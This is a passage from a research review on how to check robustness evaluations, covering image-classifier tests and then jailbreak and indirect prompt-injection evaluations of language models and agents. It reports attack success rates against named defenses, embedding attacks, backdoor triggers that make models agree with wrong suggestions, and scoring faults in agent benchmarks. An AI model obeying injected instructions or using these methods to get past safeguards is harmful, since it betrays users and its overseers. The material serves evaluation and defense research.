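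The binarization test, which retrains only a defense's last layer, plants an example that a sound attack should find. Zhou and colleagues train an entire network to hide the example and keep only the cases that strong attacks miss. PGD and AutoAttack score zero on the 206 cases by design, so these scores don't measure how well the attacks perform on a real defense. But the cases show that a model can withstand both attacks and still have adversarial examples, even when its input has only ten values.

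Verifiers may become able to find the hidden examples as they improve. The competition's 2026 version of the benchmark had 60 cases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 and proved another 14, and one of its answers counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect answers. The 2025 version had no decoys, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every case has a counterexample. A developer who knew this could have avoided false proofs without fixing the verifier.

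### The best of many attacks

When evaluators cannot compute the exact answer, they can compare one attack with the best result of many, as Cinà and colleagues do with their optimality score. For each image, AttackBench records the size of the smallest perturbation with which each attack fools the model. It then treats the smallest of these sizes as the result of an imaginary "best attack" on that image.

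The score compares two curves that show how robust accuracy falls as the budget grows. Let ρ be the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best attack leaves zero accuracy. If A is the area under an attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the best attack's curve, the score is

ξ = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

It is 1 if the attack matches the best distance on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. When the model classifies every image correctly at the start, the area is simply the average distance, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Here is an example with two attacks and three images, with distances in units of 1/255:

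| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 83% |
| Attack B | 3 | 4 | 6 | 83% |
| Best of both | 2 | 4 | 6 | 100% |

Attack A does worse than B on the third image but isn't penalized, because that image's best distance is already ε₀. In general, attacks are penalized little for failing on the most robust images, although an evaluator may care most about those images.

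Suppose someone adds a third attack that succeeds at distances of 1, 2 and 3. Attack A's score falls to 33% and attack B's to zero, although neither attack has changed. A high score therefore shows only that no other attack in the collection did much better. All of AttackBench's attacks use gradients, so a defense that masks its gradients could defeat them all and still leave their scores high. On a small network, a verifier could supply the true distances and make the score absolute.

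The comparison is still useful for choosing an attack. Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models, the best ℓ∞ attack, a targeted version of APGD, scored 97.6%, and the worst scored 32%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so even the best missed smaller perturbations that others found. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, a reason to be wary of evaluations that rely on plain PGD.

The options differ in how much they establish and in which models they can handle:

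| Test | What is known | For which models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-broken model | Adversarial examples exist | Broken defenses, undefended networks and models built to be insecure | One run of the attack |
| Exact verification | Whether each image has an adversarial example, or how near the closest one is | Small networks, and some larger ones trained for easy proofs | From seconds to more than 1,000 seconds per image |
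| SoundnessBench | A counterexample exists that PGD and AutoAttack missed | 26 small networks trained for the purpose | 5,000 training epochs per network, once |
| Best of many attacks | The smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found | Any model the attacks can run on | Up to 66,000 passes through the model per image for AttackBench's 33 ℓ∞ attacks |

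## Checks for language models and agents

Researchers built most of these checks for image classifiers, where an attacker can change the input in tiny steps, the total change has a numerical limit, and the answer is either right or wrong. Attacks on language models usually have none of these features. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce an answer that its developers trained it not to give. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page, hoping an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as email or a database) will obey them.

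### Why the image checks lose their force

Words can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel value can be changed by 1/255, so a gradient gives only a rough idea of which replacement might help. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a standard gradient-based attack, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to optimize a suffix of 20 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is therefore only weak evidence of masked gradients in a language model.

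The test behind indicator I6, that an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget must succeed, transfers least well to language models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that it can't be applied to them directly, because even unconstrained attacks could not break them without considerable manual effort. Automated attacks typically succeeded on far fewer than 100% of requests, even against undefended models, and human attackers did better. So an unconstrained attack that fails could still be working as designed.

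The image test also works because the attacker can always swap in a picture from another class. Text has no equivalent, because no known text is certain to make a particular model comply with a particular harmful request. If a model refused every request, no such text would exist.

### Twelve defenses attacked again

The weakness of automated attacks has become a less convincing excuse for a weak evaluation. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses with general search methods, tuning them to each defense and using plenty of computation. In one method, a language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. In another, a language model repeatedly alters the most promising attacks so far. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

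| Kind of defense | Defenses | Earlier attack success rate, where given | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for the first two | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | – | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
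| A hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel, MELON | Almost no missed attacks for Data Sentinel | Every attempt for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The 1% figure comes from their own run of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks. The figure for MELON is for an attacker who knows exactly how the defense works. Without that knowledge, the search still succeeded 76% of the time. The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not been scored as a success by mistake.

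Many evaluations of language-model defenses reuse a fixed list of known attack prompts. Most of the earlier checks don't apply to such a list, because it has no loss curve, no step count to double and no search that could have stopped too early. Other evaluations run a generic attack with little computation and don't adapt it to the defense.

Automated attacks have improved further since then. On a subset of the scenarios, Nasr's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to attack other models. On a set of prompt-injection scenarios, the model's attacks substantially outperformed those written by human red-teamers, although the paper notes that people may still find kinds of attack that the model misses.

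This weakens the claim that strong attacks need a lot of manual work, but it doesn't restore the unlimited-budget test. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated attacks and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. Against Opus 4.8, adaptive search succeeded 11.4% to 18.6% of the time in the harm categories the study singles out as worst. A capable automated attack can still fail on most attempts, and nobody knows what success rate a perfect attack would reach, so failure alone can't show that an attack is broken.

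### Attacking the model's embeddings

One substitute is to let the attacker change the embeddings directly. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a language model first converts each token. These numbers are continuous, so the attacker can follow gradients much as in an image, and with no limit on the changes, the attack should nearly always succeed.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, used this expectation as a sanity check. Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce incoherent output when it encounters unsafe content. Its original evaluation reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for unconstrained embedding attacks on two models, which seemed too low. Schwinn and Geisler changed the optimizer and the starting point, which raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also sampled 20 of the model's answers per request throughout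 the attack, both rates reached 100%. This last change resembles the fix for silent success in image attacks, where the search finds an adversarial example but does not return it.

The corrected attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without Circuit Breakers, which supports the expectation that a sound attack always succeeds. Sampling 20 answers per request gives an automated judge more chances to report a false success. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers by hand and found one false success, but other answers to the same request were real successes.

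The warning also proved right for ordinary text, since Nasr's group later reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers using text prompts. But a model could fail this test and still resist every prompt, because changing embeddings gives an attacker far more power than typing does. The test is useful mainly when the embedding attack fails, because the evaluator then has good reason to suspect the attack. It also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't run it on proprietary models.

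Embedding attacks can also roughly predict the results of other attacks. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared fast attacks with a set of six slower ones on 33 fairly small open models. Together, the six tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. Results from the fast attacks had a linear correlation of up to 0.87 with the set's success rate. Sending the unmodified request worked best for ranking the models, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request, compared with 1,731 for the full set.

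An evaluator could therefore be suspicious of a model that looks weak under attacks that need little compute but strong under attacks that need more. But the correlations are with six particular attacks rather than the worst case, and a defense that blocks all six could also make the results of the low-compute attacks look reassuring.

### Undefended baselines and planted triggers

A simpler substitute is to run the same attack on the model without its defense. If the attack rarely works there, its failure against the defense is weak evidence that the defense works. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Indirect Prompt Injections* from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections delivered through tools. The basic injections succeeded only 8.3% of the time against undefended GPT-4o, so there was little for a defense to prevent. The "enhanced" injections succeeded even less often,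 at 3.8%, a reversal that the comparisons between attacks are meant to detect.

An attack that often succeeds against an undefended model may still be too weak to test a defense. AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded 57.69% of the time against undefended GPT-4o, but never against a defense by Bhagwatkar et al. that rewrites each tool's output before the agent reads it. The researchers then built a three-stage attack that escalates when the earlier stages fail. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, it succeeded against their defense 30% of the time. Against PromptArmor, another filter, the first stage succeeded 8% of the time and the full attack succeeded 75.5% of the time.

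Schwinn and colleagues propose, but do not run, a test that plants a weakness in the model, much as the binarization test does for image classifiers. A developer could train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. A successful attack would then be certain to exist, and nobody would need to judge whether an answer is harmful.

The difficulty of such a test would be hard to set. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small models that answer questions correctly unless the prompt begins with a particular phrase, in which case they agree with the user's wrong suggestion. The trigger works almost every time, but the models' ordinary behavior doesn't reveal it, so a tester would have to guess the phrase. Even a very good attack could fail that test if it relies on the model's answers to improve its prompts. A fairer version would let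 prompts close to the trigger have some effect, and would report how often random prompts succeed, as the binarization test does with its R-ASR.

### Faults in the attack code

Some attacks search over tokens, although a real attacker can usually send only text. When the model's tokenizer converts that text back into tokens, it may produce a different sequence from the one the attack found. Older tools check the attacker's suffix on its own, so they miss changes where the suffix meets the surrounding text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox, checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 runs of the GCG attack, it caught 2% more impossible sequences than the older tools, and these affected 94% of the runs.

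This correction and others to how the software handles tokens raised attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, data and attack algorithm. By default, AdversariaLLM also tests the attack's prompt at every step, so it doesn't miss a success that occurs midway. These are among the few checks in this area that software can run without an analysis of the defense.

Randomized defenses also remain hard to evaluate. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) presents an attack that accounts for the whole defended system. The attack gave fairly tight upper bounds on robustness for the deterministic defenses tested, but much looser ones for randomized defenses.

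### How the scoring changes the result

An image classifier's label can be checked automatically, but someone or something has to judge whether a long answer is harmful, and most evaluations use another language model for this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of such judges with 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many judges performed close to chance. One widely used judge, from the HarmBench benchmark, correctly classified 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's.

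These figures probably exaggerate how poorly judges do overall, because people labeled only answers that a different automated judge had flagged as harmful. That leaves out the many plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But the flagged answers determine an attack's success rate, and people rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate fell to last place after a correction for false positives. Judges were also sometimes almost unanimous and wrong, so a panel of judges won't catch every error.

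Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three open models, with 50 harmful requests per model, and scored the answers in three ways. One attack, translating requests into languages with little training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success. When a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. They reviewed 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

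The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that wraps the request in a fictional story. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks up to five answers per request, the story attack's success rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

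They also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged. Every request got at least one answer with no refusal phrase. The language-model judge counted 50% of the requests as successes, and an informal manual review counted about 42%. With only one answer per request, the judge had counted none.

That 50% is higher than the 30% reached by the best of the eight attacks on the same model. The comparison isn't fair, because the attacks produced between one and 25 answers per request, not counting those used during some of the searches. But it suggests that an attack that gets K answers should be checked against the unmodified request sent K times, which it should beat, just as an image attack should beat random noise. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this matched baseline.

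Their study covers three small models and 50 requests. They didn't repeat the full experiment or validate the language-model judge, which also helped guide two of the attacks. The exact rates may therefore differ for other models, but a gap as large as 96.0% to 2.7% is hard to attribute to chance.

### An audit of an agent benchmark

Agents introduce further faults, because the evaluation also has to simulate files, emails and databases. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one benchmark for indirect prompt injection and the software that ran it, and found four:

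- **Missing attacks:** the software inserted an injection only if a free-text description of its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning. The agent never received 39 of the 43 injections, but the software counted all 43 as attacks.
- **Scoring by tool name:** an attack counted as successful if the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted it to use, whatever it did with the tool.
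- **Impossible tasks:** some harmless tasks needed files or records that didn't exist. The software blamed the defense when the agent couldn't complete them.
- **No records:** the software saved only overall percentages, so nobody could trace a result back to what the agent had done.

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a supplier in a database, and a hidden instruction tells it to look up bank details and email them to the attacker. The agent ignores the hidden instruction and looks up the supplier. If the database is on the attacker's list of tools, scoring by tool name still records a successful attack.

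Shaw measured this error by scoring the same 258 recorded attack runs both ways. The success rate was 21.7% when scored by tool name and 1.2% when scored by what the agent did with the tool, such as which address it emailed. Scoring by tool name was wrong about 53 runs.

These faults can bias the result in opposite directions. An agent looks more robust than it is when attacks never reach it, and more vulnerable when the evaluation scores by tool name. If an evaluation has both faults, the errors could partly cancel out and produce a plausible figure.

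Shaw's replacement software refuses to start unless each scenario passes several checks:

1. The injection has an exact address, such as a file path or a database column, and that address exists.
2. The agent has to read that file, email or record to do the user's task.
3. The attacker's success condition refers only to tools and database columns that exist, so it isn't impossible to meet.
4. The simulated environment contains everything the user's task requires.

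The success condition must also specify what the agent does with a tool, so that ordinary use doesn't count as an attack. The software saves every tool call, which lets others rescore a run.

These checks take little effort to run and need no judgment about the model, but they don't prove that the scoring works. A condition can name a real tool and still contain a mistyped email address. A simple active test would catch this by running one scripted agent that obeys every injection and another that does only the user's task. The first should score 100% and the second zero. Shaw's pre-run checks don't include such a test.

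### What the corrected figures mean

The largest change in Shaw's study was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whose attack success rate fell from 62.8% with the old software to zero in 43 attacks with the new software. The injected text reached the model in 41 of the 43 attacks, so failed delivery can't explain the zero. But the injections were also different, so the changes in scoring and delivery may not account for the whole drop. Shaw cautions that the new injections were subtle and fixed in advance, and that the model might follow cruder or better-optimized ones.

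An agent can also look secure because it can't use tools. Shaw first gave each model ten trivial tasks that required a tool. One model failed all ten, so Shaw treated its security as unmeasurable. Another passed all ten, although an earlier report had described it as unable to use tools.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* is by one independent researcher, Shaw, and covers a single unnamed benchmark. It uses five tools and 43 attacks, too few to compare defenses reliably on a model that already resists most of the attacks. Shaw is withholding the full set of attacks for now, which makes the results harder to check.

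However, similar faults occur in agent benchmarks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench added attacker-controlled tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of these tools as a successful attack. Letting the agent choose its own tools lowered the attack success rate from 73.58% to 9.25%. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrote information that the agent needed for the user's task, such as the amount of a bill. Correcting these cases and some overly strict scoring raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%.

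Reading the records can also explain a suspicious success rate of zero. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default instructions. The records showed that the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information to act, to make it less likely that hesitation would be mistaken for resistance. Records can also explain apparent successes. The raw results of *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) included two successful attacks in 158 attempts, but both came from a task in which the correct bank balance had changed during the experiment. When the tasks with invalid scoring were excluded, none of the remaining 140 attempts succeeded.

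Even a correctly scored attack success rate of zero applies only to the attacks the evaluator tried. *SIR* (2026) tested three leading computer-using agents with an attacker that learns from its own failures. This attacker succeeded more often against each agent than a fixed, handwritten injection and two other automated attacks did. Some of the agents had looked robust against the fixed injection.

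## How far the reported detection rates can be trusted

The quality of a check on evaluations depends on both its detection rate, which is the share of flawed evaluations it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound evaluations it flags. The main validation studies of the binarization test and the six indicators include many flawed evaluations but very few sound ones, so they provide little evidence about the false-alarm rate.

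### Defenses chosen because they were broken

The binarization test flagged 11 of 13 original evaluations, or 85%. With so few cases, this is a rough estimate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard uncertainty range for proportions from small samples, runs from about 58% to 96%.

The interval accounts for chance, but not for how Zimmermann and colleagues selected the defenses they tested. Eleven of the thirteen had already been broken, six of them by Tramèr and colleagues. Three of the four people who later designed the test belonged to that group. Those three knew the weaknesses of these defenses well, which may have helped them choose settings that showed the original attacks were too weak.

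The known flaws were also large. In all thirteen cases, the stronger attack lowered robust accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. A test that detects 85% of advanced cancers may miss most early ones, a problem medical researchers call spectrum bias. Nobody knows how often the binarization test would flag an evaluation that overstates robust accuracy by only five points.

The two defenses that nobody had broken most resemble what a reviewer of a new paper faces. The test flagged both, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 34%.

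None of the thirteen evaluations was sound, so the study gives no direct estimate of the false-alarm rate. AUTO-ART's 92% also lacks such an estimate. There is slightly more evidence about false alarms from the indicators. Of the 18 evaluations that Pintor and colleagues examined, nine look sound in hindsight: the four on which no indicator fired and the five on which I6, the test with an unlimited budget, probably gave a false alarm. That would put the false-alarm rate at 56%, with an interval from 27% to 81%. Two of the nine were very easy cases, with accuracy already at zero.

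I6 caused all five false alarms, and the other indicators flagged 15 of the 17 attacks that left robust accuracy at least ten points too high. Without I6, the paper's results would therefore give a detection rate of 88% and no false alarms in nine. However, the 17 attacks were on only seven defenses, and picking indicators after seeing the results makes them look better than they are.

### What a pass is worth

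A reader of a new paper wants to know how likely an evaluation is to be flawed if it has passed. This depends on how common flawed evaluations are to begin with. If π is the share of evaluations that are flawed, m the share of flawed ones that the check misses, and a the false-alarm rate, then

P(flawed | pass) = πm / [πm + (1 − π)(1 − a)]

For the binarization test, the miss rate m is 2/13, or about 15%. Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate a, so the 10% used here is only an illustration. If 800 of 1,000 evaluations are flawed, the test flags about 677 of the flawed ones and misses 123. It also passes 180 of the 200 sound ones. Of the 303 evaluations that pass, 123, or about 41%, are therefore flawed.

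| Share of evaluations that are flawed | Flawed among those that pass | Flawed among those that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 97% |
| 50% | 15% | 89% |
| 20% | 4% | 68% |

The 41% is very uncertain, because using the two ends of the Wilson interval for the detection rate gives anything from 16% to 65%. The false-alarm rate matters more for evaluations that fail the checks. If half of all evaluations were flawed, and the indicators flagged all of those but also 56% of the sound ones, a flag would raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to only 64%.

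The first row of the table is probably the most realistic for a new kind of defense. Of the nine defenses from ICLR 2018 discussed earlier, seven relied on masked gradients, and Tramèr's group broke all thirteen defenses it chose from later conferences. For a variant of adversarial training tested with AutoAttack, the share of badly flawed evaluations is likely to be much lower, so a pass is more reassuring and a failure is more likely to be a false alarm.

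A better validation study would need many sound evaluations. Even if a check raised no false alarms, it would take 29 sound evaluations to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 10%. Adversarially trained models whose measured accuracy has held up for years would be good candidates, as would small networks whose exact robust accuracy a verifier can compute.

Researchers could then insert one known fault at a time and see which checks detect it. Shaw did something similar for agents by scoring the same recorded runs with and without a fault. Besides the error in attack success described earlier, the comparison showed that counting impossible tasks as failures of the defense raised its measured rate of blocking harmless tasks from 6.7% to 10.3%. No comparable experiment exists for the indicators or the binarization test.

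### Which faults each check can detect

A single detection rate also hides large differences between kinds of fault. The entries below follow from how the checks work, and only some have been tested in experiments.

| Fault | Six indicators | Binarization test |
|---|---|---|
| The attack stops too early | Yes, through I4, except in some very short or very long runs | Usually, if the planted example is hard enough to reach |
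| The model masks its gradients | Often, through I1 if they are zero and I2 if the loss is noisy | Usually, unless the cause is in the last layer, which the test replaces |
| The attack ignores a detector | Yes, through I5, if the evaluator compares the classifier alone with the complete defense | Yes, if the evaluator runs both the regular and the inverted test |
| The attack receives the wrong label | Possibly, through I3 | No |
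| The attack uses the wrong threat model | No | No |

If the model already mislabels an image and the attack corrects the mistake, the attack started with an adversarial example and lost it. I3 would therefore fire if the software measures success against the true label and counts the starting image as part of the path. If the software uses the same wrong label as the attack, I3 does not fire.

A wrong threat model can make a defense look weaker than it is. For example, the first attack by Zhang and colleagues on Ensemble Everything Everywhere exceeded its perturbation budget of 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports that the largest change to a pixel was about 16/255 after two rounds of the attack and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after all 20. He found the error by tracking perturbation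 size in his own version of the attack, a simple check that neither tool includes.

Fort also argues that the perturbation budget can be too generous. He showed a lecture audience two images altered within 8/255 and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly made the same mistakes as the model, such as seeing a road instead of a house. It is hard to blame the model for mistakes that people also make, but two selected images don't show how often this happens.

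Only one defense, k-winners-take-all, appears in both validation studies, and both checks flagged its original evaluation. They also seem to agree on the improved attacks. Two indicators still flagged the repaired attack of Pintor and colleagues, which a better attack has since outperformed, while the stronger attack that Zimmermann and colleagues tested passed their planted-example test. Running both checks on the same attacks would be more informative.

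Using both checks should reduce the number of misses, but their misses aren't independent, because neither check ever detects an attack that exceeds its budget. The share of flawed evaluations that both miss should therefore be higher than the roughly 2% expected if each missed 15% independently.

### Tuning until the check passes

The designers of a defense usually run the checks themselves, and they have an interest in passing. The recommended procedure for the binarization test is to start at the hardest setting and work down, which limits how far they can tune the test in their favor. But a reader can't tell from a single reported score whether they followed that order.

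Fixed defaults would leave less room for tuning. The study used 999 inner points and one planted example for eleven of its thirteen defenses. Designers could report the result at those settings first, then explain any change.

Repeating the test can also help a weak attack pass. Suppose an attack succeeds on 93% of planted examples on average, and the passing score is 95%. On a sample of 100 images, it has about a 29% chance of passing by luck. With five attempts, each on new images, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. A sample of 512 images, as in the study, reduces these figures to about 3% and 15%. An attack that scores 4% can't pass by luck, but it might pass in an easier setting.

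A check that a reader or reviewer runs is harder to game. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined Sabre, a defense accepted at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. The Sabre paper reported 92.66% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than random guessing. On a speech dataset, it reported higher accuracy under the PGD attack (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and it identified both problems. This shows that software can do some of a reviewer's checking, although Carlini told the model which passage or figure to look at and didn't try the method on sound papers.

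The cause was a wrapper in the evaluation code that replaced a useful gradient with a poor approximation. When Carlini removed it and ran the attack for 100 steps, accuracy on MNIST fell to 0%. The designers then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each with a change to about one line:

- **Second version:** a new rounding function had a negative slope almost everywhere, so gradient attacks moved away from the adversarial examples.
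- **Third version:** another rounding step made the gradient exactly zero, and the defense appeared to have 90% robust accuracy.
- **Fourth version:** PGD raised accuracy to 100%, and reversing the direction of its steps lowered it to 4%.

I1 would have caught the zero gradient in the third version. But a finite-difference check over a tiny distance could have passed the rounding function in the second version, because the function's slope was negative between the jumps. Sabre also shows why a check's result should come with the exact version of the code, since a pass is not evidence that a version released a month later would also pass.

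*AI-Guardian* is a similar case. The defense relies on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know, and its published results also broke the checklist's rules. On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% at 1.0, where it could have changed every pixel to any value. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) lists these warning signs as reasons to expect the defense would fail, and presents an attack that reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%.

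Zimmermann and colleagues write that readers can rarely identify a flawed evaluation from the paper alone. Sabre and AI-Guardian are exceptions, probably because their results were so implausible. For subtler faults, a reviewer needs the code and the trained model. Carlini had to train his own CIFAR-10 model for one of the attacks on Sabre because the designers hadn't yet released theirs.

### Use of the checks since 2022

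Few later papers seem to have reported numbers from running either tool on a new defense. The indicators may have had more influence through other software, since Pintor and colleagues write that their work inspired AutoAttack's warnings.

The clearest later use of the binarization test is the re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, whose original evaluation scored only 60% on the test. The re-evaluation wasn't fully independent, because two of the test's designers, Carlini and Tramèr, took part. Counting this case raises the total to 12 flagged out of 14, but because the original evaluation was flawed, it provides no new evidence about false alarms.

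The case is still useful for comparing the checks, because attacks with no budget limit had worked well on this defense, so I6 might not have flagged a problem that the binarization test correctly flagged. Zhang and colleagues also report the effect of each improvement to the attack. On CIFAR-10, switching from AutoAttack to PGD with 500 steps lowered robust accuracy from 61.8% to 54.0%. Leaving out the defense's unusual voting rule during the attack lowered it to 32.6%, averaging over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%, and further tuning lowered it to 11.3%.

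Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) refer to the indicators in *PASA* but don't report the indicators' values. Their detector adds noise to an image and measures the change in the model's class scores and in a map of which pixels influenced the answer. They discuss two of the six failures, incomplete optimization and attacks that ignore part of the defense. To rule out incomplete optimization, they raised the number of PGD steps from 40 to 100 and found no significant drop in detection. This is weak evidence, because more steps don't make an attack target the detector.

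They also built an adaptive attack, which lowered the detector's AUC from 0.98 to 0.69. (The AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) A better attack probably exists, because theirs pushes the class scores towards those of the original image while also trying to change the label, and these goals conflict. The detector measures sensitivity to noise without using the original image, and an attack could target that sensitivity directly. Computing I5 would have shown how many images fooled the classifier but not the detector, and the regular and inverted binarization tests would have shown whether the attack could control the detector at all.

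Some recent papers still use an older list of five warning signs, such as a single-step attack beating an iterative one. Three of them, *HoSNN* (2023), *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) and *MPD-SGR* (2025), study spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. All three conclude that their defenses don't mask gradients.

One of the five signs is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. *HoSNN* says it "obviously" passes this test because its gradient attacks work, and the other two papers give much the same reason. But an attack that works on many images can still miss adversarial examples for others, and those are the images where random sampling would be informative.

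Spiking networks particularly need a stronger check. A pulse has no usable derivative, so both training and attacks use a smooth approximation, called a surrogate gradient. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacks commonly reuse the surrogate from training, which can make them ineffective and give a false sense of security. It tries several surrogates on each image instead. A poor surrogate can weaken both single-step and iterative attacks, so comparing them may not reveal the problem. The binarization test would check for it more directly, by showing whether an attack with that surrogate can find an adversarial example that certainly exists.

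There seems to be no published case since 2022 of someone breaking a defense after its evaluation passed the binarization test or all six indicators. Because so few passes have been reported, the lack of such cases is very weak evidence that a pass can be trusted.
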